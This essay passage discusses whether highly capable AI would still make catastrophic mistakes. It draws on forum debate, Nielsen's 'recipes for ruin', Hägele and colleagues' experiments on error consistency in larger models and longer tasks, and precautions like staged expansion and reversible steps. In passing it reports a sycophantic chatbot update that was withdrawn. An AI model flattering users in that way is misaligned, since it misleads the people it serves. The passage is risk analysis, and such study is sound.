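People disagree about both factors. The forum post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, from January 2025, argued that however capable a system becomes, there is always a harder problem at the edge of its ability. It also argued that people gain most theoretical knowledge by trying things and recording what happens, so a system doing something radically new would have no existing knowledge to rely on. The system would have to learn by failing, and one of its failures might be a catastrophe. The post treats this as a separate danger from anything such a system might do deliberately.

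One commenter replied that existing data contain much more practical knowledge than people have extracted, so a system might succeed on the first attempt at many things that nobody has done. The electromagnetic pulse supports this view, since physicists could have predicted it from what they already knew, but the vulture deaths in India support the post's argument, because nobody could have foreseen them without feeding the drug to the birds, or at least thinking of doing so.

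Another commenter expected that an extremely intelligent system would make almost no mistakes because it could simulate the world in layers. It would simulate atoms, use the results to build a model of molecules that takes less computation, and then use that to model cells, then people, then the world. The method needs surprisingly little data because the parts are alike. For example, a simulation of a million water molecules can use the same few numbers for all of them.

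This is a good reason to expect better predictions in conditions nobody has recorded, because atoms follow the same laws there. But each model that needs less computation also leaves out detail, which may include the cause of a disaster. If each of five layers had a 95% chance of preserving a particular danger, the final model would include it only 77% of the time. A planner could check important results against the more detailed layers, but would need to know which results to check. People and species also vary more than water molecules do. And the simulation has to start from the real state of the world, including details as remote as the laboratory that supplied Macquarie Island's rabbit virus.

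The commenter accepts one exception, a mind cleverer than the system itself. The system can't simulate such a mind without in effect building it, so it should be very careful about creating one.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, asks whether there could be "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap technologies that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one. If they are possible, a superintelligence that speeds up science might find within years one that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never discovered. Nielsen worries mainly about deliberate use by people, but mentions that researchers once accidentally engineered a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice.

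He takes seriously the reply that societies fix problems as they arise. He says this has worked for thousands of innovations, despite hard cases such as asbestos and leaded petrol. This approach depends on early problems being small enough to survive and on institutions having time to respond. Faster discovery would leave less time, though a superintelligence could also speed up the response. Nobody can say which effect would be larger without knowing how many of these technologies exist or how hard they are to defend against.

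### Errors in larger models and longer tasks

Experiments with AI models can test part of this debate. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into a consistent part, the bias, and a random part, the variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 100 to 10 and variance from 100 to 20. Its total error falls from 200 to 30, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 67%, so its errors are smaller overall but less consistent.

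Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models did better at every level of difficulty, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as size increased, so errors tended to become less consistent, although this trend was noisy.

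Working for longer had a clearer effect. Across multiple-choice questions, programming and safety tests, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were still less consistent, though about as accurate.

These results don't support the idea that errors vanish as models grow, but they don't show that errors stay common either. The largest Qwen3 model in the study had only 32 billion parameters, and developers have since replaced the commercial models tested. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, made almost no errors on Chandra and colleagues' physics calculations. Another limitation is that the experiments measured wrong answers and failed programs rather than how often models fail to foresee the consequences of a successful plan.

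Better models could still make more mistakes per task if people give them longer tasks. Suppose a model makes one uncorrected error in 1,000 steps and people give it tasks of 100 steps. It makes 0.1 errors per task on average. If a later model is ten times as reliable but its tasks are 10,000 steps long, it averages one error per task.

Models can correct some of these errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore doesn't reveal a mechanism that every answer overlooks. They also point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't reset the world to try again.

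### Separating capability from risk

More capable systems do not have to take more untested, irreversible actions. Fly-by-wire controls, for example, keep a powerful aircraft within conditions that engineers have tested. A planner could follow a similar rule and use its ability mainly to do familiar things better. It would give up some of the benefits of greater capability, and it would have to detect when it is about to leave the tested range.

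A planner trying something new can expand in stages. If 1,000 people have used a product without harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 30 injuries among the next 10,000 users, compared with 30,000 if the product is sold to ten million people at once. Expanding tenfold after each harmless stage keeps the expected harm at the next stage below about 30 injuries, as long as injuries appear quickly and don't depend on total use. The damage from CFCs did depend on total use.

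Reversible steps instead limit the harm from mistakes that nobody foresaw. In the model above, suppose the number of novel actions rises a hundredfold but the planner can undo 99% of them before they do serious damage. The number of irreversible actions then equals the original number of novel actions, and better foresight makes each of them safer. OpenAI's sycophantic chatbot update was reversible in this way, so the company could withdraw it within days.

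All these precautions take time, and a company or country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. Firth's *Learning from history* describes how quickly box-girder bridges spread in the 1960s. Many designers were already using them when the Milford Haven and West Gate bridges collapsed within months of each other, killing 39 people.

For some actions, even a small trial could be irreversible. Nielsen describes mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that even a few, once released, could spread unchecked. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life published a warning and abandoned the work before anyone had made such an organism.
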